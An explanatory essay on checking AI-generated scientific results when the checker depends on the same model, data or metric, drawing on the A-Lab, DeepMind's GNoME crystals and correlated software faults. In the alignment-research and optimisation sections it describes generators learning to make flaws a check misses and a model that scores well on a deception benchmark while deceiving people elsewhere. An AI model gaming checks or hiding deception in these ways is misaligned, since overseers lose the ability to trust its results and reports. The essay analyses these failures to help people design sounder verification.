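# Verifying AI-generated scientific results when the verifier relies on the same AI

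## How scientific results are checked, and where AI now does the checking

AI systems now produce many kinds of scientific results, including predicted crystals, medical images and findings about AI itself. Other AI systems check some of these results, and sometimes the same model does both. Verifying a result means finding out whether it is correct by a different method from the one that produced it. If both methods use the same model, or models trained on the same data, a successful check may be much weaker evidence than it seems. This problem arises in chemistry and medical imaging. It also matters to AI companies, because some want AI to do much of the research on whether AI is safe, and the volume of that work pushes them towards having AI review it too.

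### From a predicted crystal to a verdict

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is a good example because people do so little of the work there. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the process, which starts from a database of crystals that exist only as calculations. For each crystal, physics software has estimated whether the atoms would stay in that arrangement or break up into other compounds. The team picked 57 crystals that looked stable, or very nearly so, and whose ingredients were easy to get. Programs trained on about 33,000 published recipes then proposed starting powders and an oven temperature for each.

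At the A-Lab, robot arms mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer, an instrument that records how strongly a sample scatters X-rays at each angle. A neural network used this pattern to list the crystals probably present, and another program tested how well the list fit the measurement. If the target crystal made up more than half of the sample, the lab logged a success. If it didn't, an algorithm worked out a new recipe and the robots tried again.

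In a chain like this one, the *generator* is the system that produces a result. In the A-Lab's case, that is the calculation behind the predicted crystal. It could also be a network that reconstructs an MRI image from incomplete scanner data, or a language model that writes up a finding. The *verifier* is whatever decides whether to accept the result, and it can have several parts. The A-Lab's verifier was an instrument plus two programs, and later also the people who rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand. The *ground truth* is the fact the result is about (here, which crystals are actually in the crucible), or a measurement close enough to that fact to determine whether the result is correct.

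A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for a ground truth nobody can measure directly. For example, nobody can measure the stability of a crystal that doesn't exist yet, so the database holds a computed energy instead. Even a sound proxy can fail to answer the question at hand. Szymanski and colleagues plotted the outcomes for their 57 targets against one such energy and saw no clear relation between the energy and whether the A-Lab made the crystal. The team had already used computed energies to rule out unpromising candidates, so this is weaker evidence against the proxy than it seems, but the energy was little help in predicting which of the remaining candidates the lab could make.

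These labels describe roles, and the same software can change roles during the process. When the neural network outputs "target present", it is part of the verifier for the predicted crystal. That output is also a new claim about a particular powder, which somebody may want to verify.

### Weights, training data and shared mistakes

A trained model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Engineers feed the model examples, the *training data*, and score how far its outputs are from what they want, using a rule called the *training objective*. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and this process repeats many times. For a language model, the data is mostly text and the initial objective is to predict the next piece of it. The trained model's abilities and errors both come from its weights and the input it is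 given.

The A-Lab's pattern-reading network shows how training data can tie a verifier to a generator. For each target, Szymanski and colleagues trained a new network to identify which crystal an X-ray pattern came from. The training data covered the target and known crystals that shared elements with it, with 200 simulated patterns for each crystal that included the sorts of distortion strained or impure samples produce. The patterns for the known crystals were based on structures from experiments. The A-Lab had no experimental report for the target, so its patterns were based on the computed structure, with a correction to the size of the crystal's repeating unit. The network therefore learned to recognize the target from the same prediction it was used to test.

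Checking a powder against a predicted structure is reasonable, because a search needs a description of its target and a real powder can still fail to match. But if the prediction is wrong in a way that changes the pattern only slightly, the network may have no example of the correct structure, so the closest match on its list would be the wrong one.

Running more copies of a network doesn't fix this. The A-Lab's software ran 100 variants of each network, each with a random half of certain connections switched off. It took the most common answer and reported the fraction of variants that agreed as its confidence. This is a sensible way to catch answers that depend on a few connections, but all 100 variants learned from the same simulated patterns, so a fault in those patterns affects every variant. If 95 of the 100 agree, that shows how consistent the network is rather than how often it is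 right.

Two copies of a language model have identical weights, so they give the same answer to the same question, apart from differences caused by the randomness that developers add when the model picks its words. A second run can expose an error caused by that randomness, but it can't be relied on to expose a mistake that the weights produce nearly every time.

Two AI models with different weights can still share gaps and errors if they learned from the same data. They can also share a flawed objective. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems trained against the same reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) inherit its systematic biases. This problem is called correlated error, the tendency of two systems to be wrong on the same cases more often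 than their separate error rates would produce by chance. Bowkis and colleagues also list shared biases among human reviewers as a source of correlated error, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a check independent.

### True, new and useful are separate questions

Judging a scientific result means answering several questions, and a verifier that can answer one may be no help with the others. The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, propose that a predicted material should be credible, meaning that someone could make it; novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of known compounds; and supported by some evidence of utility. The same criteria apply outside chemistry, with "true" in place of "credible".

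Whether a claim is true depends on the sample, the patient or the program, and measurement can often settle it. Whether it is new depends on what other people have already done, which no instrument can detect, so someone has to search the literature, and the search will miss any work the collection lacks. Whether it is useful depends on what people need and can afford. For example, a predicted compound of actinium might be both real and new, but Cheetham and Seshadri note that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the element, so hardly anyone could use the compound.

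The A-Lab's record shows what happens when these questions are treated as one. In *Author Correction* (January 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues made two separate changes to their paper. They explained that they had meant the materials were new to their platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also withdrew four of 40 reported successes as inconclusive after reanalyzing the X-ray patterns by hand. Neither change could have replaced the other, because X-ray patterns don't show whether a material has been reported before, and earlier reports can't establish what a new sample contains.

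### Checking against the world, and against a model's opinion

Some checks depend on something outside any model. A powder's atoms determine how it scatters X-rays, and a program with a fatal bug crashes even if everyone who read the code thought it was correct. Other checks consist of a model's opinion, as when a researcher asks a language model whether an argument in a paper holds up. That opinion may well be right, and it is far cheaper than an experiment. But it comes from the model's weights, and if they are wrong, nothing else in the check can reveal the error.

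Most real checks combine measurement with interpretation. At the A-Lab, a diffractometer measures the powder, and software then has to interpret the pattern. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, explains that an unfamiliar pattern could come from a new material or from two different crystals mixed together. A program or a person has to choose between these readings. So a result can truthfully be described as experimentally tested even if the decisive step in accepting it was a model's judgement.

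Software engineering has the same mixture. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an automated reviewer built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, checks every proposed change to the company's code before it is merged. Claude also writes most of that code, so this check is largely the model's judgment of its own work. A retrospective analysis tested the reviewer against real outcomes, using bugs that had already caused incidents on the claude.ai service, and found that it would have caught roughly a third of them.

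Catching a third of these bugs is a real gain, because they had got past whatever checks were in place at the time, but about two thirds were still missed. The overall catch rate also doesn't show whether the reviewer does worse on bugs that Claude wrote than on bugs that people wrote, which is what one would most want to know.

### Alignment research, and why laboratories want AI to do it

Alignment research is about making AI systems act as intended and finding out whether they do. It ranges from work that is fairly easy to score to work that nobody knows how to score.

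Results are relatively easy to check with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. MASK, for instance, is a public benchmark for deception. A researcher can change how a model is trained and run the benchmark again to see whether the score has improved. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes work of this kind done by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, writing code and using other tools. The agents were built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and took on one known failure at a time, and tests chosen in advance determined whether a fix had worked. A score on a deception benchmark is still a proxy for whether the model will deceive people in use, including in situations that no benchmark contains.

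The results that are hardest to check include the judgement that a new model is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment, a judgement drawn from all the evidence about how likely the system is to be dangerously misaligned. Nobody can responsibly give a model the chance to do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers rely on honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity and experiments on models with deliberately built-in flaws. Someone then has to decide how much this evidence shows about the model in question, with no known correct answer to check the decision against. In chemistry, another group can usually measure the sample again and publish a correction, but an error in a safety assessment could be discovered only when the model causes harm.

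Laboratories still want to hand this work to AI, mostly for speed. OpenAI says it is building an automated researcher partly because it hopes automated research could help solve alignment (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It also concedes that it cannot assume safety progress will keep pace with capabilities. If AI speeds up the building of models while people do safety research at their old pace, safety research will fall further behind. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that goes further, in which today's agents help produce the evidence that the next generation is safe, that generation does the same for its successor, and people delegate more of the research each time.

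The main reason to have AI review research as well is the amount of research AI now produces. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 the agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human one. Running time is a crude measure, and much of it may go on routine work. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and choose which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Even so, they can't read everything closely, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that pressure to get through large volumes of AI-generated work will make reviewers more likely to miss mistakes.

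An AI reviewer is the obvious remedy, and OpenAI already used one for part of its own report. The company used an "agentic classifier", an AI system, to judge how often agents succeeded at what researchers asked of them. It counted only tasks with a ground-truth outcome that it could find, and left out uncertain cases. This was careful, but it means that the success rates provide little information about tasks with no such outcome, such as judging whether a model is safe to release.

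Passing a check is evidence for a result only to the extent that a wrong result would probably have failed. A new measurement on a real sample can often meet that standard, while a model rereading its own answer may fall far short of it. Most checks that laboratories use, or would like to use, fall between these two. The question for these checks is when a pass should raise confidence in a result if the checker relies on the AI that produced it.

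## What makes a check independent

When several claims have passed one check, passing a second is further evidence that a claim is true only if the false claims among them pass it less often than the true ones. A verifier can be very accurate on claims in general and still fail this condition, so independence has to be defined separately from accuracy.

A check *misses* an error when it passes a false claim. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* uses the standard statistical definition of independence, in which two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. For two checks, this means that the second misses errors the first one missed no more often than it misses errors in general. A check can also depend on the generator, if it misses that generator's errors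 more often than errors from elsewhere. An *independent check* is one that is no more likely to miss an error because the generator made it or because another check missed it. If it is more likely to miss the error for either reason, the errors are correlated.

### Accuracy is a different property

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a claim has a 70% chance of being true before anyone checks it, and that a check passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Of 1,000 claims, 700 are true and 300 are false. The check passes 665 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones, so about 92% of the 725 passing claims are true.

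If a second check has the same error rates and is independent of the first, it passes 95% of the 665 true claims and 20% of the 60 false ones. That leaves about 632 true claims and 12 false ones, so a claim that has passed twice is about 98% likely to be true. If the second check is a copy that always gives the same verdict as the first, all 725 claims pass again and the likelihood stays at 92%. Anyone who mistakes the copy for an independent check will think that about 2% of the surviving claims are false, when about 8% are.

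A second check can be more accurate than another but less useful, if it misses the same errors as the first check. Suppose the first check passes 60 of 300 false claims. An independent second check that passes 20% of false claims would pass about 12 of those 60. A second check that passes only 10% of false claims would pass 30 of the 300, and if the first check also missed those 30, all of them would survive both checks.

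*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) illustrates its theory with an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight faults that the experimenters had planted in each of two programs. Some students read the code and others tested the running program. On the second program, the readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers 49%, so testing was the weaker method. But Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two separate readers would miss 25.3% of the faults, while a reader and a tester would miss only 17.9%.

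A tester and a reader together missed fewer faults than two readers did, because the two groups had trouble with different faults. Testers missed one fault 94% of the time, while readers missed it only 15% of the time. For another fault, testers missed it 28% of the time and readers 81%. The gap between the pairs was smaller on the first program, where two readers missed 23.5% of the faults and the mixed pair missed 19.9%. The pair figures are calculated from individual miss rates on 16 planted faults, so their exact sizes don't mean much for other software.

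### How much two checks share

If two checks each miss a fraction *b* of false claims, and their misses have correlation *r*, then

P(both miss) = b² + r·b(1 − b)

The first term is the rate at which both checks would miss a false claim if they were independent, and the second is the excess from shared misses. The excess is zero at r = 0, and at r = 1 the expression equals *b*, so the second check catches nothing that the first missed. With the 20% miss rate from the example, two checks both miss 4% of false claims at r = 0, 12% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 1. At r = 0.5, a claim that has passed both checks is about 95% likely to be true, roughly halfway between the figures for one check and two independent ones. The correlation can also be negative, as it was for the second railway program, where 17.9% of the faults remained instead of the 21.7% expected under independence.

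Two readers' misses can be correlated even if neither copies the other. Littlewood and colleagues give each fault a *difficulty*, the chance that a given method of checking will miss it. Suppose two readers use the same method in separate rooms, so that for any particular fault, one reader's miss has no effect on the other's. Their misses are still correlated over the whole set of faults, because a fault that the first reader misses is more likely to be a hard one, which the second is also likely to miss. The chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is b² plus the variance of the difficulty, so that variance is the excess term in the formula above. It is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. For two different methods, the excess term is the covariance of their difficulties, which can be negative if faults that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

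Keeping reviewers apart is not enough to make them independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote programs for the same anti-missile problem and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million test cases. More than one program failed on 1,255 of them, compared with about 127 expected if the programs failed independently. The individual programs were very reliable, and many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For instance, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student who used angles to test for this forgot one of the two cases.

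### Errors that no repeat will find

Some errors are worse than hard: a given kind of check can't detect them at all. If a fraction *c* of false claims is invisible to every check of a kind, and each check misses a fraction *m* of the rest independently, then

P(all k checks pass a false claim) = c + (1 − c)·mᵏ

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first doesn't change, so the result never falls below *c*. Suppose *c* is 10% and *m* is about 11%. Each check then misses 20% of false claims overall, as in the example above, but adding checks soon stops helping.

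| Number of checks | False claims passing all of them, if independent | With 10% invisible to every check | If the checks are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

If 300 of every 1,000 claims are false, and 30 of those pass however many checks there are, then a claim that passes every check is at most 96% likely to be true, even if the checks never reject a true claim.

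The difference between independent and correlated failures gets much larger when people rely on many safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, which is no better than a single safeguard. Dung and Mai conclude that adding a less reliable safeguard is often better than adding a more reliable one that shares weaknesses with those already in place. Evidence about whether an AI system is safe can be correlated in the same way.

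Measuring the correlation between two checks doesn't reveal whether there is a floor. The correlation is about 0.44 in the table's second case, where some false claims are invisible to the checks. It would also be about 0.44 if no claims were invisible but an eighth of the false ones were very hard, with each check missing 90% of those and 10% of the others. Two checks would let through 11% of false claims in both cases. Ten checks would let through about 4% if the claims were only hard, but still 10% if some were invisible. Telling these cases apart requires a different kind of check or the ground truth.

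### Searching for something that passes

The examples so far began with claims that were probably true, but a search usually begins with many candidates, most of which are wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are true, and that a check passes 95% of true candidates and 5% of false ones, which is better than the check in the first example. On average it passes 9.5 true candidates and 49.5 false ones, so about 84% of the survivors are false. An identical second check passes the same 59 candidates. An independent check with the same pass rates leaves about 9 true candidates and 2.5 false ones, so about 78% of the survivors are true.

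Generating more candidates doesn't solve this problem. If a model keeps proposing answers until one passes, that answer is only as reliable as passing answers are in general, as Lu, Teehan and colleagues point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). In the search above, that reliability is 16%, however many attempts it takes to get a pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) how this limits AI-written code checked with unit tests, short programs that each test a small piece of behaviour. Because the tests pass some wrong programs, more computing power can't raise accuracy above a certain ceiling. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The problem was also worse for weaker models, whose wrong programs tended to pass more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026)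 replicated this link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on three sets of coding problems.

Optimising against a check can do more damage than searching, because it changes what the generator produces. If 60 of 100 draft results are sound, 30 have a flaw the check detects and 10 have a flaw it misses, using the check as a filter leaves 60 sound results and 10 flawed ones. The error rate falls from 40% to 14%, but the check misses all the remaining errors.

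Suppose the developers instead train the generator until all 100 drafts pass. For each of the 30 drafts with detectable flaws, the generator can learn either to avoid the mistake or to make it in a form the check misses. The draft passes either way. If the 30 drafts split evenly between these outcomes, there are now 75 sound results and 25 with undetectable flaws. The pass rate has risen from 70% to 100%, while the error rate among passing results has risen from 14% to 25%. The actual split depends on which change is easier for the generator to learn, and it can't be determined from the pass rate.

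A researcher who tries several analyses and keeps the one that passes a check is selecting for errors the check misses, even without intending to. So is a team that fixes only the bugs its tests reveal. About half of the faults in the programs Knight and Leveson studied appeared in more than one program. One explanation they suggest is that compilers and ordinary testing tend to catch one-off mistakes, leaving the mistakes that many people make.

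### What a verifier can share with a generator

A verifier can depend on a generator in several ways, listed here roughly from the closest tie to the loosest. The order is just a guide to how serious each one is, since a person who reads only the generator's summary may be about as dependent on the generator as a copy of it would be.

**The same weights.** In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models questions about medical images and collected their wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. Some models accept nearly anything, and some errors are more convincing than others, so Jin and colleagues adjusted for both. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

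In tests by Jin and colleagues, hiding a model's answer and having it solve the problem again did not make the second attempt independent of the first. On questions the model had got wrong, the new answer matched the old error, or was compatible with it, in 79% of cases. These were fairly small models, so stronger ones may do better. Wrong answers that the verifier approved also accumulated when the models used their own verdicts as feedback. After five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the verifier's approval.

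Developers often release families of models that differ in size but share much of their design and training. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking helped most when the solver and verifier came from different families and least when a model checked itself. Models more readily accepted mistakes from models whose solutions resembled their own. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. But bias may not fully explain why self-checking helped so little. One of the stronger families already rechecked its work in 96% of its answers, which left less for a separate check to find.

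Models from different companies can still share much of their training data. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the anti-missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. Their 48 programs came from five agent systems and used three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

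Shared training data is a plausible cause, but this experiment can't isolate it. All the agents also worked from the same written specification, and the human students had made correlated mistakes without any training data in common.

If the generator and verifier use the same description of what they study, neither can detect an error in that description. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) reports a case that at first involved no AI. A software pipeline compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counted the objects whose status, still in orbit or not, differed between them. Two programs both arrived at 932, although they were written in different languages and one never read the original files. After later checks, the figure was 220.

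Both programs used the same list of status codes that meant "gone", and treated any code not on the list, including those for docking, as "still in orbit". One catalogue closed its record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft when it docked with another vehicle, while the other recorded its landing. The programs therefore treated Gemini 8 as still in orbit in the first catalogue and wrongly counted a disagreement between the two. Comparing the programs' results was a good check on each one's arithmetic, but it could not reveal errors in the list because both programs used it.

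Rovai then showed the faulty code to three AI models and asked for a second program to check it. Of 75 attempts, 72 gave 932 again, including most of those where the request called for an independent check or forbade shared code. When the request included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 of the 30 programs still gave 932. The test covered only one task and one company's models, which couldn't look anything up. Still, many of the new programs would have looked independent to a reviewer, with new variable names and comments that cited the documentation.

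**The same metric for training and judging.** A verifier that shares no weights, data or code with the generator can still depend on it if the developers trained the generator to score well on that verifier. Suppose a company trains a model until it does well on a deception benchmark, then cites the score as evidence that the model is honest. A high score might have been good evidence before the training, but afterwards a model that had learned to do well on this benchmark and deceived people elsewhere would be expected to score well too. A *held-out test*, which the developers keep away from the system while they build it, avoids this problem until someone uses its results to choose the next version.

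A human expert has a different brain and training from the model, but may still rely on the model's account, seeing only the evidence and reasoning it presented. *VADE* (2026), which describes a system for turning professional sources into data for AI agents, compares two ways of checking an analysis. In one, a second worker derives the answer from the evidence without seeing the analysis. In the other, an inspector reads the evidence and the analysis together, and a second inspector follows up. The inspectors found most numerical errors and most cases of missing evidence, but they missed 16 of 28 defects in which the analysis was self-consistent and the evidence also supported a different answer. The separate derivation had already found all of these defects, so the comparison can't show whether the inspectors would have found defects that the derivation missed.

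Many people don't inspect what the AI produces. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied people with little charting experience as they made charts with conversational AI, and recorded only three attempts to verify the data across 60 sessions.

### What a dependent check still catches

Independence arguably matters less than it seems. Many errors are careless or random, such as a dropped minus sign or a misread column, and running the same system again is an easy way to catch them. Demanding independence could lead people to abandon a check that works.

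Ron and colleagues provide evidence for this. After showing that their AI-written programs failed together far too often, they took a majority vote within every possible group of three. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Much of that improvement comes from a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting nearly eliminated errors made by only one of the three programs, but it can't correct an error that two of them share. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, which is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together within each of the three languages.

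*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that an automatic verifier's errors were correlated when it marked several answers to the same question. GRPO is a training method in which a language model writes a group of answers to each question and learns from their scores. The correlation within a group was 0.53. The errors were nearly uncorrelated where the verifier only had to tidy up formatting, such as units and percent signs, but the correlation was between 0.38 and 0.69 where it had to interpret the structure of an answer, such as a fraction or a square root. For k verdicts with correlation r, the effective number of independent verdicts is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.53, a group of eight gives only 1.7, and a group of any size gives no more than 1/r, or about 1.9. Using the same formula, Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine language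 models judging together were worth about two independent votes.

An average can also understate the value of an extra check. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the check's value may lie in a small set of cases that can be identified in advance, such as those where a panel is split and one more vote would change the outcome. Two checks that use the same model weights can also differ in what they do. Confirming that a finished Sudoku follows the rules is much easier than solving it, and Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact. To check a fact, a model needs much the same knowledge as it needs to answer the question.

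The objection therefore holds if most of the errors wouldn't recur, no earlier check has already removed those errors, and nobody has optimised the generator against the check. It fails for mistakes built into the weights, the data or the definitions, which make up a growing share of the remaining errors each time a check removes the others. Running the dependent check is still sensible in that situation, but a pass should raise confidence very little.

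In principle, one could measure how correlated two checks' misses are and give each pass less weight accordingly. This requires cases with known answers, including enough errors to count how often both checks miss the same one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the research on software written in several versions and concluded that the approach improves reliability, but that it is hard to assess how dependent the versions in a particular system are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in life-critical software, because the required failure rates are so low.

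## Predicted crystals and the calculations that judge them

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of 381,000 crystals that it predicted to be stable, far more than laboratories could make and measure. A neural network called GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) picked out the candidates, and a physics calculation checked them. The same kind of calculation had produced the network's training data. Because the physics behind this shared calculation is well understood, we can work out which errors the check can catch and which it can't.

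### What "stable" means for a crystal nobody has made

A crystal's *formation energy* is the energy its atoms have in the crystal minus the energy they would have as pure elements, divided by the number of atoms. If it is negative, the elements give off energy when they combine. The crystal can still be unstable, because the same atoms might reach an even lower energy by forming other compounds.

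Suppose two invented elements, A and B, form a compound AB with a formation energy of −400 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt), and someone proposes a crystal A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A. Half the atoms would then be at −400 and half at zero, which averages −200. A₃B is more stable than that mixture only if its formation energy is below −200. It should therefore break down at −180, even though that is negative, but remain stable at −230, which is 30 meV per atom below the mixture.

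The *convex hull* is the result of making this comparison at every composition. If C(x) is the lowest energy that any mixture of competing compounds can reach at composition x, then

distance from the hull = formation energy − C(x)

and a negative value means that the crystal is predicted stable. The answer depends on the list of competitors. A missing competitor makes a candidate look better than it is, and a new compound can push older ones off the hull.

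The energies come from *density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate way of calculating how the electrons in a material behave. DFT replaces the hardest part of the problem with a formula called a functional, and different functionals give somewhat different energies. A typical calculation covers one small repeating unit of the crystal at absolute zero, with every atom in a definite place.

The value of this proxy can vary between databases. Song, Pang and Cheng (2026), in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, merged 55 databases and compared crystals that appeared in more than one. Distances from the hull agreed to within 50 meV per atom for only 64.2% of them. Some of the closest matches occurred because two databases had copied the same calculation, so they did not confirm the result. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental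 Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 31 proposed compounds in several databases and found that 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

### The GNoME loop

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a loop that DeepMind ran six times:

1. Programs propose candidates, mostly by taking a known crystal and swapping in other elements. They can replace all the atoms of an element or only some of them. This produced more than a billion candidates. A second route starts from chemical formulas alone and tries 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.
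2. Ten neural networks estimate each candidate's energy. Those that look stable, or close to it, go through.
3. A DFT calculation lets the atoms of each surviving candidate settle into place and computes the energy.
4. The DFT results become training data for the next networks, and the stable crystals become starting points for more substitutions.

The first network learned from about 69,000 materials in the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results. Its estimates were off by an average of 21 meV per atom, and the final network's by 11 meV. The *hit rate*, the share of candidates checked with DFT that were calculated to be stable, rose from under 6% to over 80%. On the formula-only route, it rose from under 3% to 33%.

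The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the materials in earlier databases. Many of these competed with each other, and 381,000 remained on the hull after Merchant and colleagues added them all. The new entries also displaced from the hull at least 5,000 materials that those databases had listed as stable.

Merchant and colleagues also had evidence from outside the loop. Their candidates came from database snapshots taken in 2021, and other researchers kept making crystals after that. They found 736 matches between GNoME's structures and the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of measured crystals. These matches are good evidence that the list contains real compounds, because GNoME had no part in the experiments. They don't give a success rate, because a match can appear only where someone has made the crystal, and chemists seldom publish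 failed attempts. The matches come to about 0.2% of the list, but presumably nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

A second test used r²SCAN, a more accurate functional. Of the two- and three-element crystals, 84% still came out stable, compared with about 90% for the Materials Project's own entries. This is a reasonable check on whether the networks had learned the quirks of one functional. But r²SCAN is still DFT, and the calculation gives every atom a definite position.

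### What the network and the check have in common

DFT was a real check on the network. In the first round it rejected more than nine in ten of the candidates the network had let through. But the hit rate measures how well the network predicts DFT, so it could have risen from 6% to 80% even if DFT was wrong about these crystals in some consistent way. A search through a billion candidates will also tend to collect the cases where DFT overestimates a candidate's stability.

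One consistent error involves *compositional disorder*, in which different elements randomly share the same type of site instead of each having its own. Many real crystals are disordered in this way, but DFT calculations of this kind can't represent it. If a candidate contains two similar elements, the calculation has to assign each one to specific sites, which produces an ordered pattern that the real atoms may not follow.

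Heat favours the random version. At temperature T, the stable arrangement is the one with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS

where E is the energy and S the entropy, which is larger when there are more ways to arrange the atoms. If two elements share a set of sites equally and completely at random, the entropy is k ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per site, or 38 meV per atom if half the atoms are on such sites. The ordered crystal wins only if scrambling the atoms costs more energy than that, and with two very similar elements it may cost almost nothing. At absolute zero the TS term vanishes, so the calculation never counts the advantage of disorder.

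GNoME's method of generating candidates probably adds to the problem. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of the 381,000 crystals, about 61%, to partial substitution, in which a new element replaces another at only some of its sites. If the two elements are alike, a real crystal may mix them. Many of the proposals may therefore be of the kind in which DFT is least able to detect a fault.

If a crystal passes through the loop, the network's prediction for it agrees with DFT. More rounds of the loop can't establish whether the ordered structure forms in a furnace. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge some of this, listing the entropy of atomic arrangements and whether the crystals can be made at all as open problems.

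### Two chemists read the list

In 2024, Cheetham and Seshadri examined whether the compounds GNoME predicted were credible, novel and useful. They read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in a public archive, drew 10 at random from the full list (384,870 entries at the time), and compared the symmetry of the whole list with that of known crystals.

Cheetham and Seshadri matched each of the ten random entries to a structure already in the ICSD. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than three-quarters of the list had known counterparts, the chance of ten matches out of ten would be less than 6%. Among the first 250 entries, a predicted arsenate of potassium and neodymium was almost identical to a known phosphate, with arsenic in place of phosphorus. They had yet to find any strikingly novel entries, though they expected the list to contain some.

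Some entries weren't credible either. One, TbSmF₃₀, has so much fluorine that it contains whole fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride does. A far more common problem was the ordering of ions. In TbSmSeO₂, GNoME's structure puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, although the two ions have the same charge and similar radii (0.92 and 0.96 ångströms). Cheetham and Seshadri think it virtually certain that the ions would mix across these sites, which would give a structure already known from a lanthanum compound.

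Sorting similar atoms onto separate sites usually makes a crystal less symmetrical. If this happened often, GNoME's crystals would be less symmetrical overall than measured ones, and they are. The two most common symmetry types among measured crystals account for about 16% of them but only about 2% of GNoME's. The four most common types on GNoME's list, which make up about a third of it, all lack a centre of symmetry, while only one type without a centre is among the 24 most common for measured crystals. This is stronger evidence than the hand-picked examples because it uses every entry, although it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

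Cheetham and Seshadri consider 41,667 entries, about 11% of the list, unlikely to be of practical use because they contain one of six radioactive elements. They also doubt that the proposed lithium conductors would be useful in batteries, because these contain elements such as tellurium and iodine, whose compounds tend to break down at battery voltages.

They still thought the underlying approach was sound because the overall proportions of elements were believable. Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, a new composition in a well-known family of alloys that tolerates disorder, impressed them.

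In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind said that it stood by all the claims in its paper and that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026), which examines 5,000 of the released entries, gives some support to both sides. Only 3.6% use a set of elements found in any crystal that the ICSD has added since 1980, so the combinations are unusual. But 76.8% have their elements in the same proportions as a known crystal, ignoring which elements those are. DeepMind had curated the release, so the paper treats these figures as an upper bound on novelty.

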